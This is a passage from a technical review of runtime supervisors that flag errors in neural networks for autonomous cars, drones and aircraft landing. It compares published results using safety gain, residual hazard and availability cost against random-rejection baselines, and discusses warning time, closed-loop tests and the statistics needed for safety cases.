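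At first the system rejects everything, because it has seen too few outliers to estimate the miss rate. In the experiments of Yamada and colleagues, who extended the method to retrain the score as well, 20% of inputs were outliers. If only 0.1% were, collecting the same number would take about 200 times as many inputs. The guarantee also requires the distribution of outliers to stay the same. When Yamada and colleagues switched to outliers that looked more like CIFAR-10 images, the miss rate exceeded 5% until the system had adapted. The approach suits a clinic where a doctor can examine rejected scans, and *CHILD* (2026) limits the share of cases that doctors have to review. The approach does not suit a car that needs an answer within a second, because an expert could not review the input in time.

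Another approach is to monitor whether a threshold is still safe. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) do this in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* with a test that resembles a series of bets against the claim that the error rate is at most 10%. The bettor starts with 1 unit of money. With one possible stake, each error multiplies the money by 2.8 and each correct decision multiplies it by 0.8. At an error rate of exactly 10%, the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the bettor gains nothing on average. The monitor raises an alarm if the bettor reaches 10 units. At this error rate, the probability of that ever happening is at most 10%. Three errors in a row at the start would trigger the alarm.

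Timans and colleagues tested the betting test on a stream of CIFAR-10 images with a growing share of images of house numbers. The test rejected more and more thresholds until none remained, which signalled that the model needed an update. Tracking the average error rate gave too many false alarms. The betting test avoided these but reacted later. It also needs to know whether each decision was right, so it can raise an alarm only after errors have occurred.

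Some supervisors adapt without labels by storing the inputs that look most unusual and using them as examples of outliers. Balachandran found that this method can fail when outliers are rare and arrive in bursts. During a long run of familiar inputs, the supervisor stores the most unusual of these as outliers. Similar inputs then get higher anomaly scores and are more likely to be stored too. In such streams, over 90% of the stored "outliers" were familiar inputs, and AUROC fell by an average of 0.163. A stricter test for storing inputs, based on a fixed set of familiar data, prevented this failure.

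No method without labels can fully solve the problem, because a harmless change in familiar inputs can look exactly like the arrival of outliers. Suppose 5% of inputs are outliers and they look just like the most unusual 10% of familiar inputs. Unusual-looking inputs then make up 14.5% of the stream. If they were all familiar, a supervisor with a false alarm limit of 10% could reject at most 10 of every 14.5 of them, or 69%. Without labels, it cannot distinguish the two cases, so it can catch at most 69% of the outliers. An expert could distinguish them by labelling a random sample of the unusual-looking inputs.

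## Measuring the effect on the whole system

Recall and the false positive rate describe a supervisor's decisions, but not how many accidents those decisions prevent or how often they stop a vehicle needlessly. These effects also depend on the fallback, on how early an alarm comes and on which errors would have done harm. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose measuring them as safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost. The same four researchers argued that year for scoring supervisors on the network's errors, and this paper shows that counting errors can miss these effects.

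### From rewards to three measures

The definitions start with two rewards for every state of a vehicle and its surroundings. The mission reward measures progress on the task, and the safety reward measures how safe the state is. A car driving normally gets a high safety reward, and a car that has just hit a pedestrian gets a very low one. An output's mission return, M, and safety return, S, are the sums of the corresponding rewards from the moment after the output until the end of the journey.

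For an input x, an evaluator compares the returns of up to three systems: one that uses the network f alone, one that adds the supervisor m, and an ideal one whose network f* is always right.

- Safety gain = average of S<sub>f,m</sub>(x) − S<sub>f</sub>(x)
- Residual hazard = average of S<sub>f*</sub>(x) − S<sub>f,m</sub>(x)
- Availability cost = average of M<sub>f</sub>(x) − M<sub>f,m</sub>(x)

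The averages cover the whole operational design domain (ODD) and weight each input by how likely it is. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the network without a supervisor. This sum is the same for every supervisor of the same network, so it is useful for checking published results.

Nobody can calculate the exact returns, because that would take a complete model of the vehicle and its environment, so evaluators approximate them using a labelled test set. In the simplest approximation, the safety return is 0 for an accepted error and 1 otherwise, and the mission return is 0 for a rejected correct output and 1 otherwise. Safety gain is then the number of errors caught, residual hazard the number of errors missed, and availability cost the number of false alarms, each divided by the number of inputs.

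The supervisor in the opening table caught 80 errors, missed 20 and raised 45 false alarms on 1,000 outputs. Its safety gain is therefore 0.080, its residual hazard 0.020 and its availability cost 0.045. Dividing the safety gain by the share of errors (0.1) gives the recall, 80%, and dividing the availability cost by the share of correct outputs (0.9) gives the false positive rate, 5%. The residual hazard equals the generalized risk.

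This approximation treats all errors as equally harmful. Guerin and colleagues object that misreading a stop sign as a speed limit is worse than misreading a limit of 30 as 20. The approximation also leaves correct rejections out of the availability cost, although the fallback interrupts the journey in those cases too. The total share of rejected outputs is the safety gain plus the availability cost, or 12.5% in the example.

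### Three systems, each scored in two ways

Guerin and colleagues built three systems and scored each supervisor twice, with different approximations of the returns. The first was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 79% accuracy, tested on ordinary images and on copies with altered brightness. Two supervisors applied the same outlier detector, one to the classifier's own features and the other to those of an autoencoder.

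When the researchers scored the two versions on the classifier's errors, the autoencoder version had a safety gain of 0.184, a residual hazard of 0.140 and an availability cost of 0.304. The version with the classifier's features had a lower safety gain (0.074), a higher residual hazard (0.251) and a lower availability cost (0.154). The autoencoder version also had a much higher safety gain when they counted every altered image as a hazard, whether or not the classifier got it right.

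The other two systems allowed a comparison between counting errors and measuring what happened to the vehicle.

| System | What the scoring counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian braking | Frames with a detection error | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Pedestrian braking | Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |
| Drone landing | Unsafe landing sites rejected | 0.805 | 0.195 | not measured |
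| Drone landing | Safety of the site finally chosen | 0.108 | 0.212 | not measured |

The researchers tested the braking system in a simulation where a car drives down a city street and a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The car brakes if a detector reports a pedestrian in a critical zone ahead. The supervisor stops the car if the image has too little contrast or if a detection appears suddenly in front of the car. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with faults such as smoke, sun glare and missing pixels.

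The supervisor did better on the error count than at preventing accidents. It dealt with about three quarters of the bad frames and raised false alarms on 6.5% of all frames. Without a supervisor, 15% of the 53 runs (about eight) ended in an accident, and the supervisor prevented only half of these. It also reduced the car's availability by 80%.

The two availability figures differ so much because the car does not restart after an emergency stop. Each run lasts 220 frames, so a false alarm in frame 44 counts as one error but can eliminate the remaining 176 frames of driving. A car that could resume after a few seconds would lose less, so the 80% figure depends on this fallback as much as on the supervisor. The simulation also let the car stop instantly and did not count any danger from stopping.

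The drone needs an emergency landing site after losing track of its position. A network labels each pixel of a reduced-resolution camera image as road, building, tree and so on, and the system picks circular sites that contain no pixels with forbidden labels. The supervisor examines these sites again at full resolution and rejects any in which it finds road or building. If no site is left, the drone stops its motors and parachutes down where it is.

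The researchers tested this on 420 aerial images, most of them artificially degraded. The supervisor rejected about 80% of the unsafe sites. (The gain and hazard in that row add to 1, so they appear to be shares of the unsafe sites, not of all sites.) But when the researchers scored the place where the drone would land, the supervisor removed only 0.108 of the total hazard of 0.320, or about a third.

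False alarms explain much of the difference, because the drone, like a car on a motorway, has no neutral fallback. If the network correctly finds one safe meadow and the supervisor rejects it, the drone may parachute onto a road, so the safety gain for that image is negative. An error count that ignores false alarms leaves out this harm, as does the usual risk-coverage curve, which assigns no harm to a rejection.

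### Three supervisors on a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues applied the measures to their runway detector. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. They counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway, placed its box too inaccurately or added a false box. By this definition, 20.2% of the test images were errors.

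The ODD supervisor checks the aircraft's position and attitude, the out-of-distribution (OOD) supervisor checks four properties of the image, and the out-of-model-scope (OMS) supervisor checks the detector's raw scores. The table shows the results on the ordinary test images. The last three columns are calculated from the paper's figures. The share of images rejected is the safety gain plus the availability cost. Multiplying that share by 0.202 gives the safety gain from rejecting the same number of images at random. The error rate among accepted images is the residual hazard divided by the share accepted.

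| Supervisors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected | Gain from random rejection | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 20.5% | 0.041 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.1% | 0.039 | 19.9% |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 10.6% | 0.021 | 18.1% |
| ODD and OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 34.9% | 0.070 | 19.5% |
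| ODD and OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27.7% | 0.056 | 17.6% |
| OOD and OMS | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 27.3% | 0.055 | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 40.8% | 0.082 | 17.7% |

Together, the three supervisors removed 48% of the errors, but they also rejected 40.8% of the images. Rejecting that many images at random would have removed 40.8% of the errors. The error rate fell only from 20.2% on all images to 17.7% on the accepted ones.

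Most of the real improvement came from the OMS supervisor. About 38% of the images it rejected were errors, nearly twice the overall error rate of 20.2%. For the ODD and OOD supervisors, the shares were 22% and 21%, close enough to the overall rate that chance could explain the difference in a test of this size. Adding the OOD supervisor to the other two removed more errors, but only in proportion to the extra images it rejected.

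The gain from combining supervisors nearly matches the sum of their separate gains, which Dario and colleagues see as evidence that the supervisors complement one another. But three supervisors that rejected 20.5%, 19.1% and 10.6% of images at random, independently of one another, would come even closer to that sum, reaching about 85% of it compared with 76% for the real supervisors. A falling error rate among the accepted images as supervisors are added would be stronger evidence. Adding the OMS supervisor lowers this rate whichever supervisor it joins, but adding the OOD supervisor does not.

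The scoring is somewhat unfair to the ODD supervisor, because it counts a false alarm when the supervisor rejects a correct output from outside the permitted approach. It also treats each image separately, whereas an aircraft takes many images during a landing and might rely on its other instruments during a short gap. The paper still concludes that availability is too low for safety-critical use.

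Whether the supervisors are worth having depends on the losses that Chow's rule assigns to errors and rejections. If each rejection has a loss of 1 and each accepted error a loss of E, the expected loss per image is the residual hazard times E, plus the share of images rejected. With the figures above, using no supervisor gives the lowest expected loss when E is below about 2.7. The OMS supervisor alone is best from there to about 5, and the ODD and OMS supervisors together are best up to about 5.7. Above that, it is better to reject every image and land without the detector. Using all three supervisors is never clearly best. An error in landing an aircraft is surely more than six times as bad as a rejected image, so this detector would need to make far fewer errors before any of these supervisors could make it worth using.

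### Corrupted images

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues degraded the same test images with five kinds of corruption at three severity levels. The recorded position and attitude stayed the same, so the ODD supervisor could not detect the change, and they tested only the other two supervisors. The table shows six of the 15 conditions.

| Corruption | Errors without supervisor | OOD: safety gain | OOD: availability cost | OMS: safety gain | OMS: availability cost |
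|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, mild | 0.242 | 0.089 | 0.311 | 0.050 | 0.076 |
| Fog, severe | 0.293 | 0.281 | 0.666 | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| Frosted-glass blur, medium | 0.386 | 0.060 | 0.134 | 0.062 | 0.108 |
| Defocus blur, medium | 0.421 | 0.421 | 0.579 | 0.094 | 0.116 |
| Noise, mild | 0.319 | 0.319 | 0.679 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Noise, severe | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.184 | 0.047 | 0.085 |

In five of the 15 conditions, the OOD supervisor caught every error, but only by rejecting every image. Under mild noise it rejected 99.8% of images, although the detector was right on 68% of them. In severe fog it caught 96% of the errors but also rejected 94% of the correct outputs.

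Where the OOD supervisor accepted a larger share of images, it did not distinguish bad outputs from good ones. In mild fog it rejected 40% of images and had a safety gain of 0.089, slightly below the 0.097 expected from random rejection. It is useful because it separates corrupted images from clean ones, so its value depends on how often corruption occurs. If one image in ten had severe noise and the rest were clean, its safety gain would be 0.119, compared with 0.072 for random rejection at the same rate.

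Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable here because such corruption is rare. This is reasonable for a brief camera fault but harder to accept for fog, which can last for the whole approach and is when a pilot would find it hardest to take over by eye.

The OMS supervisor, the most useful of the three on clean images, did badly on noisy ones. Under severe noise, the detector was wrong on 81.6% of all images but on only 36% of those the supervisor rejected, so rejecting images at random would have worked better. This is likely because the supervisor checks the raw scores of the boxes the detector reports, and has nothing to check when noise makes the detector miss the runway altogether. The researchers recommend filtering out corrupted images with an OOD supervisor first and passing the rest to the OMS supervisor, which fits these results.

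### Rejecting at random as a baseline

Random rejection is a useful baseline because any supervisor ought to beat it and its safety gain is easy to calculate, by multiplying the rejection rate by the classifier's error rate. The baseline also affects how results from other studies should be read. The CIFAR-10 supervisor that used the classifier's own features rejected 22.8% of images, and 32.5% of the classifier's outputs were wrong. Random rejection at that rate would have a safety gain of 0.074, the same as the supervisor's. The autoencoder version did a little better than chance, with a safety gain of 0.184 compared to 0.158 for random rejection.

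In *Drive the Thoughts*, one baseline monitor flags a driving model's plan if it leaves less than two seconds to the vehicle ahead. It flagged 4 of 9 unsafe plans and 33 of 91 safe ones. Flagging 37 of the 100 plans at random would catch 3.3 unsafe ones on average, so with only nine unsafe plans, this result does not show that the rule works better than chance.

In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) included a random supervisor in their experiment. Their own supervisor learns readable rules for when a car's object detector is reliable, based on weather, road type, time of day, brightness, contrast and blur. From 6,127 photographs, it formed ten groups of similar conditions and linked two to unreliable detection. An engineer can read, for example, that the detector should not operate on clear nights in city streets when visibility is poor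 in a particular way.

The supervisors were scored first on all missed objects and then only on hazardous misses, in which the detector overlooked a stopped car directly ahead.

| Supervisor | All misses: safety gain | All misses: availability cost | Hazardous misses: safety gain | Hazardous misses: availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.2018 | 0.2357 | 0.0015 | 0.4311 |
| Decision tree | 0.1935 | 0.2064 | 0.0011 | 0.3956 |
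| Neural network | 0.0327 | 0.0497 | 0.0048 | 0.7686 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0.0175 | 0.0145 | 0 | 0.0320 |

The table does not support the abstract's claim that the fuzzy supervisor increased safety more than existing supervisors did. The fuzzy supervisor had the lowest safety gain on all misses and caught no hazardous ones. Its availability cost was low because it rejected only 3.2% of images. However, 55% of the images it rejected contained a missed object, compared with about 41% of all images, so its rules carry some information about detection errors.

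Salvi and colleagues attribute the low gain to having already excluded the conditions in which the detector was unreliable, which left little for a supervisor to improve. Yet the detector still missed objects in around 40% of the remaining images. Hazardous misses occurred in only about a dozen of roughly 2,300 images (about 0.5%), too few to be strong evidence for or against a benefit from supervision. The neural network supervisor caught most of them, but it rejected 77% of all images, so random rejection at the same rate would have caught most of them too.

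The results also fail the consistency check. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every supervisor, since all of them monitored the same detector on the same images. For all misses, the totals range from 0.396 for the random supervisor to 0.475 for the neural network, so small differences between supervisors in this study mean little.

### Does the warning come in time?

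A correct alarm prevents an accident only if enough time remains for the fallback to work. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, measured how early several supervisors detected that a simulated car was about to leave its track. The recordings contained 265 such failures, some in darkness, rain, fog or snow, and others in sunshine because the researchers had deliberately used a faulty driving network.

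The table gives averages over these conditions. Recall is the share of failures for which the supervisor raised an alarm one, two or three seconds ahead. ThirdEye uses attention maps, which estimate which parts of the image most influenced the network.

| Supervisor | Recall at 1 s | Recall at 2 s | Recall at 3 s | Precision at 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 100% | 99% | 84% | 89% |
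| Ensemble of 5 networks | 100% | 97% | 84% | 71% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 98% | 95% | 83% | 34% |
| SelfOracle | 94% | 79% | 64% | 53% |
| ThirdEye | 93% | 89% | 82% | 24% |

All the supervisors recognised most failures one second ahead, so a study that ignored timing would show little difference in recall between them. At three seconds, the ensembles had clearly higher recall than SelfOracle, which uses only the camera image. With the faulty networks, SelfOracle's recall at three seconds was only 41%, probably because the weather and the track looked as they had in training. The ensemble of five reached 81%. It needed only 2.5 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor because the driving network is small.

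Each set of failures came with only one uneventful drive for comparison, so precision would be much lower on real roads, where hours pass without a failure.

Grewal and colleagues take three seconds of warning as sufficient at the simulated speed of 30 mph, citing earlier work in the same simulator. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026), a study of object detection for braking, assumes that a car at speed v needs v/(6 m/s²) + 0.4 seconds to stop. That is 2.6 seconds at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second), 3.7 seconds at 20 metres per second, and 5.4 seconds at 30 metres per second. Three seconds would therefore not allow a full stop from motorway speed, although the car could still slow down and hit the obstacle less hard.

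Newer work tests complete driving systems in traffic. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) connects Apollo, an open-source driving system, to the CARLA simulator. Its supervisor, FusionMonitor, combines signals from the modules that detect objects, predict their movement, plan the route and control the car. It uses the last ten frames to estimate whether a collision will happen within three seconds. The tests covered cross traffic at an intersection and vehicles cutting in on a highway.

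With thresholds aimed at a 5% false-alarm rate on safe frames, FusionMonitor recognised 47% of the frames before a highway collision and 76% of those before an intersection collision. SelfOracle recognised 31% and 53%. A simple rule based on time to collision recognised 23% and 22%, perhaps because a car in the next lane looks harmless until it cuts in. A warning counts only if it comes within the last three seconds before the collision. By the braking rule above, a car can stop within three seconds only from about 56 km/h or less, and according to the study, this window does not guarantee enough time to intervene.

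The share of collisions that came with a warning has to be measured separately from frame counts. On the highway, SelfOracle gave at least one warning before 97% of the collisions, and FusionMonitor before 81%. When the researchers required ten warnings in a row, SelfOracle's share fell to 12% and FusionMonitor's to 35%. Such a requirement can suppress isolated false alarms, but each extra frame delays the response, and some collisions happen without a warning.

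Isolated false alarms matter even at a rate of 5%. The highway test had about 550 frames per run, nearly all safe, so that rate means about 27 false alarms in an average run. They may come in clusters, but braking at the first one could still interrupt many safe journeys, as the pedestrian experiment showed.

### When the supervisor takes control

The studies of warning time checked whether an alarm came before each failure, but nothing acted on the alarms. Finding out whether an alarm would have helped requires a closed-loop test, in which the simulated vehicle responds to the alarm, so the supervisor's decision changes the images the camera records next.

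*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a supervisor of this kind that can do more than stop the car. It detects objects independently of the driving network and checks each planned path against rules on collisions, lanes and progress. If it rejects all the network's plans, a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, selects a manoeuvre such as braking, creeping forward, steering round an obstacle or reversing. The supervisor then checks the new path against the same rules before the car follows it.

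In simulated tests with rare events, this system improved the results of three driving networks without retraining them. Most of the newly completed routes had previously ended in a collision, and collisions with pedestrians and animals almost disappeared. On some other routes, the car avoided the collision but then stood still because no manoeuvre in its library passed the rules. These routes are not full successes under the benchmark's success rate, though they would be if only collisions were counted. The rides also became less comfortable.

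This result suggests that making each alarm less disruptive can reduce the loss of availability, as can raising fewer false alarms. Ferreira and colleagues list other responses that keep a vehicle operating. A system can remove haze from the image and run the network again, switch to a backup sensor, inspect the scene more closely with a high-resolution camera, or replace an uncertain choice between "car" and "truck" with "vehicle". A false alarm rate that would be too high if each alarm triggered an emergency stop may be tolerable if it only triggers a second look.

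Evaluators of closed-loop results also need to separate preventable collisions from unpreventable ones, because no supervisor of a car's forward camera can prevent every collision. *Check Your Blind Spots* counts a collision as preventable only if it is not a side or rear impact and the need to brake arose early enough for the car to stop. Most collisions on its 155 simulated routes did not meet these criteria, so including them all would make even a perfect braking system seem to do little. The study also counts missed braking and unnecessary hard braking separately, and says that its experiment describes braking behaviour, not driving safety.

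### What simulation can and cannot show

The main advantage of simulation is that researchers can run the same scene twice, with and without the supervisor. On a real road, nobody can know whether a car that stopped would otherwise have hit someone. The simulator also records the actual position of every pedestrian and vehicle, so the evaluator needs no human labels.

A simulation can leave out the errors a perception supervisor is meant to catch. Some tests of driving systems feed the simulator's exact object positions into the planning software, so the detector never runs. The Apollo experiments ran the whole system, from camera to brakes. But simulated images differ from real ones, and this affects the supervisor as well as the network. An autoencoder trained on clean computer graphics may recognise simulated fog more easily than real fog, or it may reject real images because of sensor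 noise that the simulator does not reproduce.

Simplified simulations can also make a supervisor look more effective than it would be on the road. If the simulated car can stop within one frame, an alarm that would come too late for a real car can still prevent a crash. Unnecessary stops also do no harm when the simulation has no traffic behind the car. Evaluators can test how much these assumptions affect the results by repeating the runs with realistic braking and following vehicles.

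Simulated tests also contain dangerous scenes more often than real driving does. In the pedestrian experiment, somebody stepped in front of the car in every run, and most runs had a fault in the image. If only one journey in a thousand were like this, a safety gain of 0.075 in those journeys would prevent about one accident in every 13,300 journeys, and false alarms in the other 999 would cause nearly all of the lost availability. The definitions of the three measures account for this by weighting each input by its likelihood, but those likelihoods can't be estimated from a set of dangerous scenes. An evaluator has to estimate them from records of ordinary driving and measure the false alarms there as well.

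## What a safety argument can claim for a supervisor

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides a top claim, such as "this car stops at stop signs reliably enough", into smaller claims, each supported by test results, analyses or design documents. Anyone who doubts the top claim can then look for the weak step. Measurements such as safety gain can serve as evidence, but the safety case must also include an argument that the measured values will hold in operation.

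### Where a supervisor enters the argument

Engineers often draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation, which links goals to their assumptions, strategies and evidence in a diagram. Cheng and colleagues drew one for their toolbox nn-dependability-kit. The top goal is that the network functions correctly, assuming there are no hardware faults or programming errors. Goals for four phases support it: data preparation, training, testing and operation. Projection coverage is evidence that the data are complete. The supervisor, which checks on/off patterns of neurons, is evidence for the operation phase, when there are no correct answers to compare against.

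Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, object that this diagram doesn't show why the combined evidence meets a numerical safety target. *CUBICS* (2026) describes a similar gap in runtime monitoring generally. Monitors typically report whether the system has violated a constraint, but a safety case needs a failure probability and a measure of confidence in it.

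Kläs and colleagues propose a safety case with two branches. In the first, engineers argue that they have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and in the second, that the probability of a dangerous failure is below a target. Safety standards usually set no such target for software, because software in the same state always gives the same output for the same input, so its faults are not random. But a trained network very probably still contains faults, and tests can estimate how often inputs in operation will trigger them. A supervisor belongs in the second branch, as a way to lower that probability.

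### Multiplying errors by misses

For an error to go undetected, the network has to make it and the supervisor has to accept it:

P(undetected error) = P(error) × P(miss given an error)

If the network is wrong on one input in 1,000 and the supervisor misses 1% of those errors, one input in 100,000 produces an undetected error. At ten images a second, that is one undetected error every 2.8 hours on average.

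The second factor, the supervisor's miss rate, has to be measured on the network's own errors. Suppose a supervisor catches 99% of the outliers in a benchmark, but only 30% of this network's errors resemble those outliers. If the supervisor catches 20% of the other errors, its real miss rate is 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 80%, or about 56%. The probability of an undetected error is then about 56 times the estimate based on the benchmark. The miss rate also applies only to the trained network it was measured on, so a safety case needs new evidence after retraining.

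A miss rate measured on the right errors can still mislead if the evaluator averages it incorrectly. In a hypothetical example, the detector and the supervisor both do worse in fog.

| | Inputs | Errors | Share of errors missed | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 90,000 | 90 | 10% | 9 |
| Fog | 10,000 | 500 | 60% | 300 |
| Total | 100,000 | 590 | 52% | 309 |

Weighting the two miss rates by driving time gives 15%, which would predict 89 undetected errors instead of 309. This estimate is too low because most errors happen in fog, where the supervisor is also weakest. *CUBICS* notes the further difficulty that the system may not know for certain whether it is in rain or at night.

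Adding a second supervisor raises the same problem. If each of two supervisors misses 10% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss only 1%. But suppose neither can detect 5% of errors, for example because both read features in which a dog and a cat look alike. If each still misses 10% overall, it misses about 5.3% of the remaining errors. Even if those misses are independent, the pair misses about 5.3% of all errors, five times the expected share. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) notes that estimating the joint behaviour of several monitors requires either data on all of them running together or strong assumptions of independence. Recording both supervisors' decisions on the same errors takes little effort compared with collecting the errors, so there is little reason to assume independence.

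### One learned component checking another

An assessor may object that if nobody can verify a neural network well enough to trust it, a second network that judges the first needs verification too. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) explains why older practice doesn't answer this objection. Engineering standards recommend runtime monitoring for many kinds of system error, but predicting when a learned model is wrong is a different kind of task, and the supervisor's predictions have their own error rate.

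The usual reply is that the supervisor adds redundancy, so it doesn't have to be reliable enough to support the safety claim alone. An undetected error requires both the network and the supervisor to fail on the same input. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) argues that a machine learning model can't reach the required guarantee by itself but potentially can with a monitor. At the extreme, a monitor that warns about every input makes the network safe but useless. The argument assumes that the fallback is safe, which is doubtful for a car on a motorway or a drone over a town.

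Redundancy resolves the logical objection, but the safety case still needs evidence that the network and its supervisor fail on different inputs. This evidence is easier to find when the supervisor has its own source of information, such as radar. Supervisors based on training data did badly in a 2021 benchmark by Ferreira and colleagues, who then planned to combine them with monitors based on explicit models.

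### How many errors a test needs

Suppose a supervisor catches all n errors in a test. If its true miss rate is m, the probability of this result is (1 − m)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate is the value of m at which this probability falls to 5%, which is approximately 3/n for large n. To claim a miss rate of at most 1%, an evaluator therefore needs about 300 errors if the supervisor misses none, and more if it misses any.

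| Misses in the test | Errors needed to show a miss rate of at most 1% | Inputs needed if the network errs once in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 299,000 |
| 1 | 473 | 473,000 |
| 2 | 628 | 628,000 |

These numbers are for 95% confidence. At 99.99%, the level in Kläs and colleagues' example, the test needs 917 errors even if the supervisor misses none. A good supervisor can also fail by chance. One with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of catching all 299 errors in the 95% test.

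The errors in the test have to be independent and representative of those in operation. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 299,000 images in little more than eight hours, but neighbouring images are nearly identical, so their errors are not independent. If the evaluator keeps only one image every ten seconds, collecting 299,000 takes about 830 hours. A better network needs a longer test because it makes fewer errors. At one error in 10,000 inputs, the test needs about three million inputs.

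Splitting the claim into two factors doesn't by itself reduce the data needed. An evaluator could instead test the network and supervisor together and count only undetected errors. To show that these occur on at most one input in 100,000, the evaluator needs about 300,000 inputs without one, the same number as before. The split helps if errors can be collected more easily from another source, such as a simulator or a search for difficult scenes. The evaluator then has to argue that the supervisor would catch real errors as often as it catches these.

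Such tests fall far short of the strictest targets, such as those in aviation. According to Valentin and colleagues, the industry aims for at most one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this rate through failure-free flying alone would take about three billion hours. Airlines make roughly 40 million flights a year, so if flights average two hours, that is almost 40 years of all commercial flying. A safety case for an airliner therefore has to combine test results for the network and its supervisor with arguments about the design and about other safeguards that can stop an undetected error from causing an accident.

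### A worked target for a stop-sign detector

Kläs and colleagues show how a supervisor's detection rate changes what the rest of the argument has to prove. In their example, a network recognises stop signs on public roads in Germany. The target is for it to miss a sign without a warning in at most 0.2% of cases, and every statistical claim has to hold with 99.99% confidence.

1. **Testing.** If the car never leaves the intended conditions, a test on 100,000 images of stop signs is enough, provided the network misses fewer than 149. The observed rate has to be below 0.149% to show with this confidence that the true rate is below 0.2%.
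2. **Use outside the scope.** The car might cross into France, or Germany might redesign its signs. The example puts the probability of such cases at 0.05%. Because nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the scope, Kläs and colleagues assume that the network always fails there. This uses up a quarter of the target.
3. **Catching errors inside the scope.** A network with a 0.2% error rate makes about 200 errors on the test images. If the supervisor catches 85 of them, or 42.5%, the evaluator can claim a detection rate of only about 30% at the required confidence.
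4. **Catching use outside the scope.** Satellite navigation can show that the car has left Germany. If half of the out-of-scope cases are abroad and the check recognises 99% of those, it catches 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, or 49.5% of all out-of-scope cases.
5. **Wrong labels.** If 0.1% of the labels are wrong, each of them might hide an error, so the evaluator subtracts another 0.1 percentage points.

The table shows the highest error rate that the test may support, as an upper confidence bound, after each step.

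| Included in the argument | Permitted error rate |
|---|---|
| Testing only | 0.20% |
| Use outside the scope | 0.15% |
| Supervisor for errors inside the scope | 0.21% |
| Location check | 0.25% |
| Wrong labels | 0.15% |

The supervisor makes the target easier to reach, but label errors cancel out the combined gain from the supervisor and the location check. A supervisor with a proven detection rate of 90% instead of 30% would raise the permitted rate in the third row to about 1.5%. But catching errors inside the scope doesn't help with the 0.05% of cases outside it, so no supervisor of that kind could meet a target of 0.04%.

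### Can anyone justify a detection rate for the unfamiliar?

Kläs and colleagues include the location check in the calculation but leave out advanced detectors of out-of-scope inputs, such as those that measure how much an image resembles the training data. They see no reasonable way to justify an absolute detection rate for these detectors, because an evaluator has a representative sample of inputs inside the scope but no representative sample of inputs outside it. The evaluator can measure the false alarm rate and compare detectors on chosen outliers, but cannot estimate from either result what share of all out-of-scope inputs a detector will catch. Kläs and colleagues still recommend installing these detectors as a last line of defence, without counting their effect in the numerical argument.

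Engineers can measure the effect of the location check because its limits are simple and the accuracy of satellite navigation is known. But the figure of 49.5% depends on an estimate that half of the out-of-scope cases are abroad. If only a fifth were, the check would catch 19.8% of them. Kläs and colleagues accept expert judgement for such estimates if it is sufficiently pessimistic.

Learning theory supports part of their position. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang (2024) proves that out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is not learnable in several settings. The paper uses probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory, in which a task is learnable if some method, given enough training data, very probably comes close to the best possible result.

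For example, haze in an image of a runway could be ordinary morning weather that was rare in the training data, or smoke from a fire. The supervisor should accept the image in the first case and reject it in the second, but it will make the same decision in both if the training data are the same.

Fang also gives conditions under which OOD detection is learnable and argues that the assumptions behind some of the impossibility results may not hold in practice. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) distinguish uniform learnability, in which one amount of data is enough for every case the theory allows, from non-uniform learnability, in which the amount can depend on the case. Several of the negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform requirement, and the paper provides algorithms and the amount of data they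 need.

These results make OOD detection look less hopeless, but they don't provide the number that Kläs and colleagues say is missing. If the amount of data needed depends on what the unfamiliar inputs are like, an engineer who doesn't know what they are like can't tell when there is enough. A theorem that some method can learn the task also doesn't give the detection rate of the supervisor in a particular car. Conformal methods bound the rate of missed failures for a particular monitor, but the bound in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) includes an extra term for any difference between the calibration data and the data encountered in operation.

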